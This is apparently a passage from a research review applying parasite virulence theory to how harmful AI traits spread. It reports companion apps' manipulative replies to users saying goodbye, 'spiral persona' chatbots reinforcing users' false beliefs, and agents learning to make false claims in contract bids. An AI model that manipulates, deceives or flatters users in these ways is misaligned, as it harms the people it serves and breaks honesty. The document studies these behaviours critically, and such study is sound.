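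Merged models pose a different problem. If someone merges a reduced-refusal model with an ordinary one, the researcher has to divide credit for the merged model between its parents, and the two families are no longer independent. Laufer and colleagues excluded merges from their comparison of relatives and found them considerably rarer than other kinds of derivative. They warn that if merging becomes more popular, nearly all the models on the site could join into one connected network, leaving few separate families to compare. Weights may help researchers trace a merge's parents, since Horwitz and colleagues correctly identified both parents of every merge in a small experiment with three image models.

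Models also disappear from hosting sites. After 10a Labs collected its data, the second most productive repackaging account vanished from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. A researcher who collected data later would have undercounted the descendants of the models that account had copied. If sites remove reduced-refusal models more often than ordinary ones, reduced refusal may look less successful than it is, because copies can survive on other sites. Regular snapshots of a whole site would show which models disappeared and when.

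Finally, some records are wrong. Every model uploaded before 2 March 2022 has that date on its page. 10a Labs used a single pass by a language model to classify models as reduced-refusal, and did not check the results against human judgements. Random errors of this kind would probably make a real advantage look smaller, but errors linked to popularity could create a false one. For example, publishers might describe popular models more fully, which would lead the classifier to recognise their reduced refusals more often.

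## Harmful traits that help their carriers spread

People who copy a reduced-refusal model usually know what it does and want it. The selection argument also predicts that some traits will spread while harming the model's users, as a cold spreads by making people sneeze. Biologists have studied this problem in parasites and call the harm to the host virulence.

### When harm pays

For most of the twentieth century, biologists expected parasites to evolve towards harmlessness, because a parasite gains nothing by killing the host it lives on. As Kun, Hubai and colleagues (2023), in *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?*, recount, Anderson and May showed that this need not happen. Their argument uses $R_0$, the average number of new hosts that one infected host infects when nobody else has the parasite yet. In a simple version,

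$$R_0 = \frac{\beta(v)}{k+v}$$

Here $v$ is the rate at which the parasite's harm removes hosts, $k$ is the rate at which the parasite loses hosts for any other reason, including recovery, and $\beta(v)$ is the number of new hosts each infected host infects per month. If $v$ and $k$ are both 0.1 per month, an infection lasts 1/(0.1 + 0.1) = 5 months on average.

If harm to the host ($v$) had no effect on the transmission rate ($\beta$), the parasite would do best with $v$ at zero. But a parasite that multiplies faster in its host tends to do more damage and infect more people, so $\beta$ may rise with $v$. Biologists call this the transmission–virulence tradeoff. More harm is an advantage as long as it raises $\beta$ by a larger factor than it shortens the infection.

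Suppose $\beta$ grows with the square root of $v$. $R_0$ is highest where the slope of its logarithm is zero:

$$\frac{1}{2v} - \frac{1}{k+v} = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad v = k$$

Selection therefore favours a level of harm equal to the rate at which hosts are lost for other reasons. If that rate rises from 0.1 to 0.4 a month, so does the favoured level of harm. The table compares a mild strain with a harsh one, using $\beta = 2\sqrt{v}$.

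| | Mild strain (v = 0.1) | Harsh strain (v = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| New hosts per month | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| $R_0$ if k = 0.1 | 0.63 × 5 months = 3.2 | 1.26 × 2 months = 2.5 |
| $R_0$ if k = 0.4 | 0.63 × 2 months = 1.3 | 1.26 × 1.25 months = 1.6 |

The harsh strain wins in the last row because most hosts would soon have been lost anyway, so driving them away costs it little.

The favoured harm equals $k$ only when $\beta$ grows with the square root of $v$. If $\beta$ grew with $v$ to the power of 0.2, the favoured harm would be a quarter of $k$, though it would still rise in proportion to $k$. If $\beta$ grew in direct proportion to $v$, the favoured harm would have no limit. *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* gives the same general rule, that parasites evolve maximum virulence when the tradeoff is a straight line and intermediate virulence when it levels off.

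The model includes only harm that stops a host from transmitting. Kun and colleagues point out that damage done after the infectious period doesn't shorten that period, so selection doesn't favor reducing the damage.

### Rabbits, and a reassurance about viruses

The best-known example of virulence evolving is the myxoma virus, which Australia released in 1950 to control its wild rabbits. The virus causes only a minor skin growth in its South American host, but it killed an estimated 99.8% of the European rabbits it infected. The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues collected samples from the wild for decades and tested them on laboratory rabbits, so they could measure changes in the virus even while wild rabbits were becoming more resistant.

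According to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*, slightly milder strains of myxoma virus dominated within two years. They still killed 90–99% of infected rabbits, but more slowly, which gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* explains that the mildest strains did not take over because rabbits' immune systems could control them. So harming rabbits helped the virus spread partly by keeping them from recovering. *Virus shedding kinetics and unconventional virulence tradeoffs* notes that researchers originally described the myxoma tradeoff as one between virulence and recovery.

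Myxoma virus never became harmless to European rabbits. *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain* reports that most of the milder Australian strains still killed 70–95% of infected rabbits, and that growing resistance among rabbits probably selected for greater virulence again. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* reports that virus samples from 2012–2015 could all cause acute death in laboratory rabbits.

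Boudry reassures readers worried about evolving AI that viruses often become less lethal and parasites almost never kill off their host populations. The myxoma virus fits both statements, but it is not very comforting. It killed close to 100% of infected rabbits at first, so its lethality had almost no room to rise, and selection then favoured strains that still killed most of the rabbits they infected. A population can also survive a parasite that kills a large share of its members.

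A trait that starts out mild may become more harmful. Kun and colleagues report that smallpox became more virulent over the centuries, and that studies of HIV found virulence falling in Uganda, unchanged in Switzerland, and rising in Italy, the United States and the Netherlands. Boudry's "often" is fair, but it gives little guidance about a particular AI trait unless we know how harmful the trait is now and how its harm affects its spread.

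The evidence for the tradeoff is also thin. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, found surprisingly few demonstrations of it. Experimenters often measure weight loss or anaemia, whereas the theory is about rates of death, transmission and recovery. Kun and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which parasites that replicated faster did more harm and spread more easily. But only nine studies related transmission directly to virulence, and the levelling-off of transmission at higher virulence was not statistically significant. This is a serious gap because the model's intermediate optimum depends on that levelling-off.

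So it would be unwise to use the model to calculate how harmful an AI trait will become. It is more useful for comparisons, such as judging which of two products is likely to develop the more harmful traits.

### Predictions for AI products

| Term | For a parasite | For a trait of an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Host | An infected animal | A user whose assistant has the trait |
| β | New infections from each host per month | New users who get the trait from each existing one per month |
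| v | Deaths caused by the infection | Users who stop because of the harm |
| k | Other deaths, and recoveries | Users who stop for other reasons, such as price or the retirement of a model |

A trait will probably become more harmful when it spreads from user to user than when its survival depends on keeping one user. A persona in a private account lasts only as long as its user keeps talking to it, but a prompt posted on a forum can survive after the person who posted it loses interest.

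The closest biological comparison is between parasites that pass from parent to offspring, which need a host healthy enough to breed, and parasites that pass between unrelated hosts. Cressler and colleagues say there is strong evidence that the first kind do less harm. For example, among the nematode worms that live on fig wasps, species that spread more between unrelated wasps do more harm. In experiments with other parasites, increasing transmission from parent to offspring made the parasites less harmful.

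*Persona Parasitology*, an online essay, similarly predicts that personas that get people to post a lot online should end up much more harmful than those in private relationships. It bases this prediction on parasites that spread through carriers such as mosquitoes or survive outside the host. Cressler and colleagues conclude that no simple rule holds for mosquito-borne parasites. The evidence on parasites that survive outside the host comes mostly from comparing species, and some of it suggests the opposite. The parent-to-offspring evidence seems to be a sounder basis for the prediction.

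A researcher could test whether the way prompts spread affects a mildly harmful trait, such as how often an assistant urges the user to keep chatting. Two groups of users would start with the same assortment of prompts. In one group, people could recommend their prompts to newcomers. In the other, whenever someone stopped using the assistant, a newcomer would receive a slightly altered copy of a prompt belonging to someone who had stayed. After ten rounds, the researcher would run all the prompts on one archived model, as Fenner tested virus strains on laboratory rabbits, and compare how often the assistant urged users to keep chatting under each group's prompts.

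In the second group $\beta$ no longer matters, so selection should remove harm that drives users away but not harm that keeps them. An assistant that makes people dependent lowers $k$, as the harsher myxoma strains reduced the rabbits' chances of recovery. Selection for retention can therefore favour harmful assistants even if no user passes anything on.

**User turnover.** The model also predicts more harm where users change products quickly for ordinary reasons. The biological evidence is mixed. Cressler and colleagues describe several experiments in which parasites became more virulent when their hosts died early. In another experiment, researchers replaced 80% of the hosts and the parasites became less virulent. A later explanation was that fewer hosts then carried several strains at once, which reduced the competition that favours virulent strains. The prediction might similarly fail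 for people who use several assistants side by side.

Simply comparing turnover and harm across products would be misleading, because harm itself makes users leave. The researcher would need differences in turnover that are not caused by harm, such as between a product that students get free for one term and another that they get free for three years. She should also compare products of the same age. Theory predicts higher virulence early in an epidemic, when many hosts are left to infect, and a new product may gain and lose users quickly at the same time.

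Even a clear result would not establish selection, because deliberate design could produce the same pattern. A manager whose customers leave after two months has less reason to care whether they would be happy after a year, and might choose to make the product pushier. To separate the two explanations, the researcher would have to check whether anyone chose the harmful trait.

**Safeguards.** A partial safeguard can make a harmful trait worse. Marek's disease, a poultry infection, became deadlier after farmers began using vaccines that kept birds alive without stopping them from passing on the virus. Suppose that warnings and support prevent half of the departures a harmful trait would otherwise cause, but do not affect how often users share it. The denominator becomes $k + v/2$, and the $v$ that selection favours doubles to $2k$. Protected users would then leave because of the harm as often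 as they did before the safeguard, and unprotected users would leave twice as often. A safeguard that prevents sharing avoids this problem.

### The spiral personas

In 2025, some users began spreading prompts that made chatbots take on a particular kind of character. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) calls them "Spiral Personas" because they repeatedly brought up spirals, along with recursion and their own consciousness. Many users came to believe they had "awakened" a being, and posted manifestos on its behalf. They also shared "seeds", short prompts meant to produce a similar persona in someone else's chat, and "spores", collections of text that let a specific persona continue elsewhere, including on another company's model.

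Lopez searched by hand through hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts that might fit the pattern, and a few other websites. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, a small number after that, and a sudden rise at the start of April. The vast majority of cases started with GPT-4o, although most large models could keep a persona going. Lopez also tried a few of the seeds, and about half produced a persona of the right kind, even on GPT-5.

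So people were copying a trait that could be inherited. How much harm it did is less clear. Lopez considers most of the personas parasitic, mainly because they reinforced users' false beliefs, but says that psychosis was the exception and that the effects ranged from preventing a suicide to causing one. These are one observer's judgements of public posts.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a chat log in which a user questioned a chatbot's supposed "emergence" by bringing it articles and accounts from people they knew. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and convinced the user that they were in danger because of what they had discovered. In the model's terms, this made recovery less likely. The log is evidence that one conversation harmed a user, but not that the harm helped anything spread.

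To test whether harm helped the personas spread, we would need three kinds of data that Lopez's search could not provide.

- Denominators. Lopez roughly estimates that people started 15.8 billion chats with GPT-4o between April and early August 2025, so even thousands of cases would be a tiny fraction. We don't know how many people saw a seed and ignored it. A search of public posts also misses people who kept a persona to themselves, and the prediction about passing between users requires comparing the two groups.
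- Variants. Nobody has catalogued the seeds and scored how harmful each one's persona was. Without this, we can't tell whether the more harmful ones did better.
- Measured copying. We don't know which users got their persona from a seed and which arrived at one without it.

Many users probably did arrive at such a character without a seed. Some were upset to find ideas they had developed with their chatbot appearing elsewhere, and Lopez takes this as a sign that the main themes arose independently in most cases. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) also found similar themes recurring in prompts bred to spread between agents, largely regardless of the idea being spread. Learning would explain this well, because models trained on similar text may produce similar characters when people talk to them about consciousness, without any copying between users.

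The timing also supports learning. The sudden rise in April suggests that the model had changed, and Lopez mainly suspects an update on 27 March rather than the better-known flattering update a month later. The personas became less common after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on 7 August, and a commenter on *Persona Parasitology* says that its withdrawal seems to have stopped new cases from forming at scale. If so, $R_0$ on the remaining models was probably below 1, meaning that each case led to fewer than one new case on average and the personas could not keep spreading by themselves. Lopez did find a few new cases after 7 August, but this is compatible with an $R_0$ below 1.

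Some readers rejected the comparison with parasites. One argued that users may have believed that the personas were sentient and needed help, which would make posting their messages misguided altruism. Lopez replied that an infected ant might also feel happy, and that the host's motives don't decide whether something is a parasite. I think the two points are compatible. The belief may explain why people copied the seeds, and selection would then favour the seeds that produced it most reliably. But the reader is right that calling the personas parasites doesn't explain why people spread them.

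*Persona Parasitology* adds that the pattern of information is what gets copied, while the persona is more like a symptom. A sincerely friendly persona could therefore belong to a pattern that spreads at its users' expense. The essay predicts that distinct strains will appear, each specialised for one way of spreading. If the phenomenon still looks uniform in late 2026, the essay says, that will be evidence against strong selection.

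*Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) still describes the spiral as the central image in communities interested in AI sentience, which seems to suggest uniformity. But it cites Lopez's 2025 account for this, so it provides little evidence of what has changed since.

For a better test, a researcher could collect every seed she can find in archived posts, including those nobody reused, and use dates and shared wording to work out which seeds descend from which. She would run each seed on the same archived model with simulated users, and have graders who don't know the seed's history score the harm. If the more harmful seeds left more descendants than milder ones copied from the same source, that would support the parasite comparison. She would still need to ask why people changed the seeds, because according to Lopez, users and their personas deliberately designed and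 tested them.

### Companion apps

Apps that offer an AI friend or partner have a commercial reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers classified the replies.

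In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were manipulative, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. De Freitas and colleagues had expected this, because a public benefit corporation runs Flourish and it had no advertisements or paid extras at the time. They think the difference comes from what each app is designed for.

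This is a good case for the design explanation, but the study does not include the companies' instructions or training targets, and its comparison group is only one wellness app.

The tactics work, at least briefly. In an experiment, 1,161 American adults each chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies.

| Reply to a goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages people sent afterwards |
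|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | – | 0.23 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 |
| Claiming to need the user | 21% | 0.93 |
| Pressing for an answer | 20% | 1.46 |
| Hinting at something left to say | 16% | 3.60 |
| Pretending to hold the user back | 13% | 1.59 |

The published shares add up to slightly more than 100%. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra messages. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that about three-quarters of the people had repeated that they wanted to leave. Demand is therefore a poor explanation for the tactics, even if it explains why people use companion apps.

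The table does not look like the result of effective selection for longer conversations. Hinting that there was more to say kept people talking far longer than any other tactic, but the apps used it less than half as often as the two least effective tactics combined. A company that had tested the tactics and wanted only longer conversations would not choose this mix either. One possibility is that the models were imitating clingy characters from fiction, which would be learning rather than selection. The comparison is rough because the experiment tried only one wording of each tactic, on people who had just met the chatbot, and regular users may react differently.

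Selection could also act among the characters within an app. Character.ai offers millions of user-created characters. If clingy ones attract more use and the app then displays them more prominently, clinginess could spread without the company asking for it. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose from popular characters displayed on the screen. A researcher could check for this kind of selection by repeating the goodbye test on characters picked at random, including ones that hardly anyone uses. If popular and unpopular characters are equally manipulative, selection among characters does not explain the manipulation.

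In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the tactics also made people more inclined to leave the app and to speak badly of it, especially when the language was coercive or needy. In the model, the tactics raise $v$ and probably lower $\beta$, so selection should work against them unless a company keeps whichever version produces the longest sessions.

De Freitas and colleagues say that many companion apps have long sessions but lose a lot of users over the long term. This seems to fit the prediction about user turnover, but manipulation may be causing some of those losses. To test the prediction, app companies would have to ask departing users why they left, then compare manipulation with only the departures unrelated to it.

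## Evolution experiments with populations of language model agents

In an evolution experiment with language model agents, the experimenters know why agents disappear because they wrote the rule for which agents are removed. They can also trace where each new agent came from, since the copying program can log its parent, whereas most models on Hugging Face have no documented parent.

An experimenter can also start the same population ten times and see whether it changes the same way each time. Most usefully, she can copy agents at random in some runs to check for drift and mutation bias.

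Biologists have long run evolution experiments with microbes. In Richard Lenski's experiment with bacteria, twelve populations descend from one ancestor, and researchers can thaw frozen samples of that ancestor to compete with its descendants. Agents are even easier to store than bacteria. If they differ only in their prompts, an agent's prompt serves as its whole genome, and anyone can read those few lines of text.

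### Two markets and a control

In Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic markets, all twenty agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and their system prompts were rewrites of one plain instruction to answer arithmetic questions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same question, which asked for the difference between two products of five-digit numbers.

Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, and the other charged them 1 unit for each token of output. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and Claude rewrote that survivor's prompt "with variation" to create a replacement.

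The two markets were about equally harsh at first. An agent facing fines needed to be right 80% of the time to break even, and at the starting accuracy of 37% it would lose about 215 units a round. An agent paying for tokens used 309 on average and so lost 209 units. Either agent would typically go bankrupt in the fifth round.

The table gives averages over ten runs of each market and ten of the control with random copying.

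| | Errors fined | Tokens charged | Random copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Agents descended from the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

The market with fines changed quickly after replacing only about 18 agents per run, fewer than one for each place in the population. Selection can work this fast when the starting prompts differ a lot, agents with bad prompts soon go bankrupt, and only the best five agents reproduce. It would be much slower if customers tolerated a mediocre assistant for months.

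The lineages also show why a control is necessary. Random copying alone eliminated about 13 of the 20 founding lineages, so the loss of most lineages does not by itself show that selection was responsible. The market that charged for tokens replaced agents at almost the same rate as the control, which makes the two easy to compare. In eight of that market's ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder, which never happened under random copying.

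Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents that answered at least one question. The correlation was nearly as high in the control runs (0.78), so the link comes from the language model and not from the markets.

Pilgrim and colleagues expected this link and designed the task around it. The experiment is good evidence that penalizing one trait can ruin another, but it cannot show how often this happens between traits that nobody expected to be linked.

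The market is also very simple. The agents never trade or communicate, and all the results come from one language model. A pilot study helped to set the population size, the number of rounds and the rewriting instruction. Pilgrim and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration that evolution can happen under these conditions, and they do not claim that the conditions are realistic.

### What rewriting does without selection

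The rise in accuracy under random copying was statistically significant before correction for the paper's twelve tests (p = 0.039) but not after (p = 0.117). The test statistic implies that accuracy fell in at most two of the ten runs, which suggests mutation bias rather than drift.

We can roughly estimate how much this bias contributed in the market with fines. The control gained 29 points over about 50 replacements. If the gain is proportional to the number of replacements, the 18 replacements in the market with fines would add about 11 points. That is a fifth of the 57-point rise, so selection would account for most of it. The estimate could easily be wrong, because rewriting a prompt that already works well may not improve it.

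Running every prompt and its parent on the same few hundred questions would be more precise. Each control run produced about 48 rewritten prompts that were then used to answer questions, which gives roughly 480 pairs across all the control runs. Pilgrim and colleagues have published their prompts and data, so anyone with access to the model could do this.

Other experiments give good reason to expect a bias. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), language models passed texts along chains of 50 steps. At each step, a model rephrased the text it received, continued it, or wrote a new one inspired by it. No text had more descendants than any other, so selection could not have caused the changes in the texts.

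They compared each text at the end of a chain with the one at the start and fitted a straight line:

$$\text{final value} = I + s \times \text{initial value}$$

If $s$ is between −1 and 1, repeating the process brings texts closer and closer to the value $I/(1-s)$, which they call an attractor. Suppose $I$ is 800 characters and $s$ is 0.2. A text of 500 characters grows to 900 after one chain and 980 after a second, while a text of 3,000 characters shrinks to 1,400 and then 1,080. Both are approaching the attractor, 1,000 characters. The strength of the attractor is $1-s$, here 0.8.

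The experiment covered six models and four properties of the text: length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity. The fitted lines implied an attractor in every combination of model, task and property. Looser tasks had stronger attractors. This is relevant to evolving prompts because Pilgrim and colleagues gave Claude a loose task, in which it could add or remove sentences and constraints, or change the framing.

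The direction of the bias can depend on the model. Texts tended to get shorter when GPT-3.5 or Llama3-8B passed them on, and longer when GPT-4o-mini or Mixtral-8x7B did. Repeating the market experiment with another model rewriting the prompts would therefore require new control runs, because Claude's apparent bias towards longer and more careful prompts might disappear or reverse.

Populations can also become uniform without selection. In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024), Perez, Léger and colleagues arranged agents in networks where each agent wrote a new story based on its neighbours' stories. Over ten generations, the stories usually became more like one another and less like the originals. This happened fastest when every agent could read every other agent's story. The researchers ran only five simulations of each kind and call the results preliminary.

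Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, found even stronger convergence in computer programs. They asked a language model to alter a short program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change. They repeated this with 50 wordings of the request and three starting programs. In 87% of these 150 chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared. The model mostly swapped details, such as left for right, inside a few templates. A traditional method that replaces random parts of a program did not converge this way.

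Ten evolving populations may all arrive at similar prompts only because the same model wrote them, so the similarity does not show that the market favoured those prompts.

### Cooperation and imitation

The experiment in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) had selection but no random copying. Twelve agents played a game in which one agent decides how much of its money to give another, who receives twice that amount. Everyone gets richer if everyone gives, but each agent does better in the short run by keeping its money. Agents never met the same partner twice, but they could see how a partner had recently treated someone else.

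After twelve rounds of giving, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote strategies of their own. This continued for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models. On average, populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative, while those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o did not.

Even for Claude, only three of the five runs succeeded. The first generation gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of its money in those runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population must start above some threshold of generosity to succeed. That is plausible, but with only five runs, there is a one in ten chance that the three successful runs would have the three highest starting averages even if initial generosity had no effect.

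It is unclear whether selection made Claude's populations more generous. In Claude's best run, new agents often gave more than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents often gave less. One would expect this if Claude tends to make strategies more generous when it rewrites them and GPT-4o tends to make them less generous. Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility and say that ruling it out would require testing new agents against an unchanging group of opponents.

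They also checked whether survivors were more generous than the agents that dropped out. They report that selection increasingly favoured generosity in six of ten generations in Claude's best run and two in GPT-4o's, and they describe the effect as quite weak. Six of ten is not much more than chance would produce, and the best of five runs is not typical.

A control for selection would have to choose survivors at random and also shuffle their scores. New agents see the survivors' scores, so with random survival alone they could still choose to imitate whichever survivor did best. The game's instructions also tell agents to maximise their money and state that the best-performing half will survive, so the agents can plan for survival in a way that Pilgrim and colleagues' agents could not.

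Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated a population of 512 people who each use an AI assistant. Every user picks one of three models and tells it to be either selfish or public-spirited. The assistants then play games in which selfish choices hurt the group. Afterwards, users compare results with a random peer and may copy that peer's model and instruction. In the standard form of the rule, the probability of copying is

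$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\pi_{\text{peer}}-\pi_{\text{self}})}}$$

where $\pi$ is a user's payoff and $\beta$ sets the strength of selection. Willis and colleagues scaled payoffs from 0 to 1 and set $\beta$ to 1. A peer who does better by 0.2 then gets copied 55% of the time. If $\beta$ is 0, the probability is always 50% whatever the payoffs, so this method includes a built-in way to make copying random.

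When the assistants played in larger groups, the populations ended up mostly selfish and the group as a whole did badly. But the users had asked for selfish assistants. Each assistant followed its user's instructions, and the users were collectively worse off because so many gave the same instruction. This is a different problem from assistants turning against their own users, so the result supports Hendrycks less than it appears to.

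Even harsh competition doesn't test selection unless later agents inherit traits from earlier ones. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, let agents starve in a simulated world and found that they traded most when food was moderately scarce, though most settings had only one run. The agents were responding to scarcity. No agent inherited a strategy from an earlier game, so the deaths did not change the traits of later agents.

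### Agents that learn to win

Competition can also make agents more harmful through learning. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, election messages or social media posts that would win over an audience. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of each version.

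Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for harmful content. In the results for training with text feedback, a 5-point gain in win rate means the trained model beat the original 55% of the time.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | Harmful content | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
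| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist language and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. They had told the models to stay truthful, but harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. Real people also preferred Llama's pitches from after training to those from before, choosing them in 56% of 925 comparisons.

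The paper's abstract makes the link between higher sales and deception look closer than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from Llama without text feedback and the second from Llama with text feedback. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading while sales hardly improved, so in that case, at least, the deception does not seem to have been a side effect of selling more.

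In each experiment, one model changed through training, which is learning. A company that trained its sales assistant on customers' choices would be doing much the same thing. The audience was selecting if the units are messages, since it kept one and rejected another, but no model competed with or replaced another.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had a private description of what it could really do. The client, played by GPT-4o, saw only the bidders' public statements. After a contest, an agent reflected on it and rewrote its own instructions once. Another copy of GPT-4o, which could see the private descriptions, counted the false claims.

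The agents won far more often after rewriting their instructions. Without explicit permission to deceive, GPT-5 increased its win rate from 6% to 48%, and Qwen3-Max increased its win rate from 8% to 44%. The share of turns in which GPT-5 said something deceptive rose from 64% to 78%.

GPT-5 already made at least one false claim in 94% of sessions before any rewriting, and it did so in 98% afterwards. Starting to lie therefore cannot explain the eightfold increase in wins. GPT-5 may have learned to tell better lies, or just to write better bids.

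Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, which in game theory means that once everyone uses it, a rare alternative cannot spread. Testing that would require adding a few honest agents to a population of deceivers and having agents copy successful strategies, but no agent in this experiment copied another. The condition they call "Neutral" was self-reflection without any advice to be honest or deceptive, not random copying.

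They argue that deception wins because it works in many situations, while honest strategies often fail outside the one where they developed. They tested strategies in nine new scenarios, and Qwen won all nine after guidance to deceive and about six after guidance to be honest. If each scenario counts as one trial, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a fifth of the time. Guidance to be honest also did not make agents reliably honest. Gemini and Kimi still deceived in about 40% of their turns after receiving it, and made more false claims per session than agents with no guidance.

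A researcher could tell the two kinds of change apart by switching off one process at a time. If she stopped Ying and colleagues' agents from rewriting their instructions, deception would stop increasing. If she stopped replacing agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' markets, accuracy would stop changing.

The distinction also affects how to catch the problem early. In the condition without guidance, Gemini's private reflections included an explicit choice to deceive in 80% of turns, so reading them would have given plenty of warning. The agents that gave cheap wrong answers had no plan to deceive, so catching that problem early would require looking at which prompts were spreading and what the market was paying for.

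### A more decisive experiment

A researcher testing whether selection would make a harmful trait spread among agents should give her random-copying runs the same turnover as her market runs. She could pair each market run with a control run that removes the same number of agents in the same rounds, but chooses at random which agents to remove and which to copy. Then she wouldn't have to guess how much mutation bias had accumulated in each. She should also use more than ten runs, since ten were too few to settle whether the control in the arithmetic experiment had really changed.

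She should also make evolved agents compete with their ancestors. She could put ten of each in one market, copy prompts exactly so that rewriting has no effect, and count both kinds after two generations. If the evolved agents have gone from 10 out of 20 to 16, their odds have risen from 1 to 4, which gives a selection coefficient of ln(4)/2, or about 0.69. Average profits were enough to predict the winner in the arithmetic markets, because the agents didn't affect each other. They aren't enough in a game about giving, because generous agents may prosper together and still lose to a few stingy ancestors.

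If selection adapted the agents to their market, they should do worse in a different one. Biologists test this by swapping organisms between habitats. The published averages suggest that if the arithmetic agents were swapped, one that is right 10% of the time would lose about 350 units a round to fines, and one that uses 443 tokens would lose 343 where tokens cost money. Both would typically go bankrupt in the third round. If mutation bias had produced the prompts instead, we would have no reason to expect each group to do best in its own market.

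The experiment should be run with several base models because a trait may depend on how one model tends to behave. Ideally, the researcher would vary the model that runs the agents separately from the one that rewrites their prompts. Pilgrim and colleagues used Claude for both and switched off its extended thinking. An agent with a calculator could give a short, correct answer, so penalizing token use might not reduce accuracy.

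The most important addition is a buyer who can check quality. In the market that charged for tokens, nobody cared whether the answers were right. In the bidding experiment, the client could not check whether a claim was true. Both setups make it unusually easy for bad agents to succeed, although some real customers are in a similar position.

We can estimate how much checking it would take to reverse the collapse in accuracy. Suppose agents pay 1 unit per token, and buyers check a fraction $q$ of answers and fine an agent $F$ for each mistake they find. A careful agent that uses 443 tokens and is right 94% of the time spends 283 more on tokens than a silent one that uses 160 and is right 10% of the time. It also makes 84 fewer mistakes per hundred answers. Being careful pays if

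$$0.84 \times qF > 283, \quad \text{or} \quad qF > 337$$

Buyers would have to check about 67% of answers if the fine were 500, but only 7% if it were 5,000. The calculation leaves out agents between these two extremes, which might do better than either. But the researcher can test its prediction by raising the rate of checking from one set of runs to the next and seeing where accuracy recovers. The same approach would work for bidding if clients sometimes inspected the finished job before paying.

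### Whether the experimenter is a breeder

Someone who agrees with Boudry could object that none of this is natural selection. Pilgrim and colleagues wrote the payment rule, decided when an agent should disappear and had a program copy the winners. They describe the design as "akin to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function". The experiment is therefore a breeder scenario, and because people controlled all the copying, it cannot show that AI systems would escape such control.

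This objection is correct, but the results are still relevant because the safety of breeding is in dispute. The researchers deliberately selected for short answers by penalizing token use. Accuracy collapsed as well, although nobody selected for wrong answers, so breeders do not reliably get only the traits they select. Similarly, a dog breeder who selects for short legs may also get dogs with bad backs.

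The same thing could easily happen in an ordinary business. A manager who tries several prompts, drops the expensive ones and copies the cheap ones is applying much the same rule, perhaps without checking the answers. Vallinder and Hughes similarly interpret their generations as moments when users switch to another agent or providers change the prompts of agents that are doing badly. In both cases people control the copying, but they may not foresee what other traits will come with the one they want.

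Letting simulated users do the copying, as Willis and colleagues did, only partly answers the objection, since the researchers still wrote the rule that the users follow. It would be better to let real people choose, edit and share prompts for their own work while the researcher only keeps records. She could randomise which prompts newcomers see first, and ask people why they copied the ones they chose. If a trait spread even though users said they disliked it, and prompts with the trait were copied more because of it, breeding would have produced a trait that the users doing the breeding did not want.

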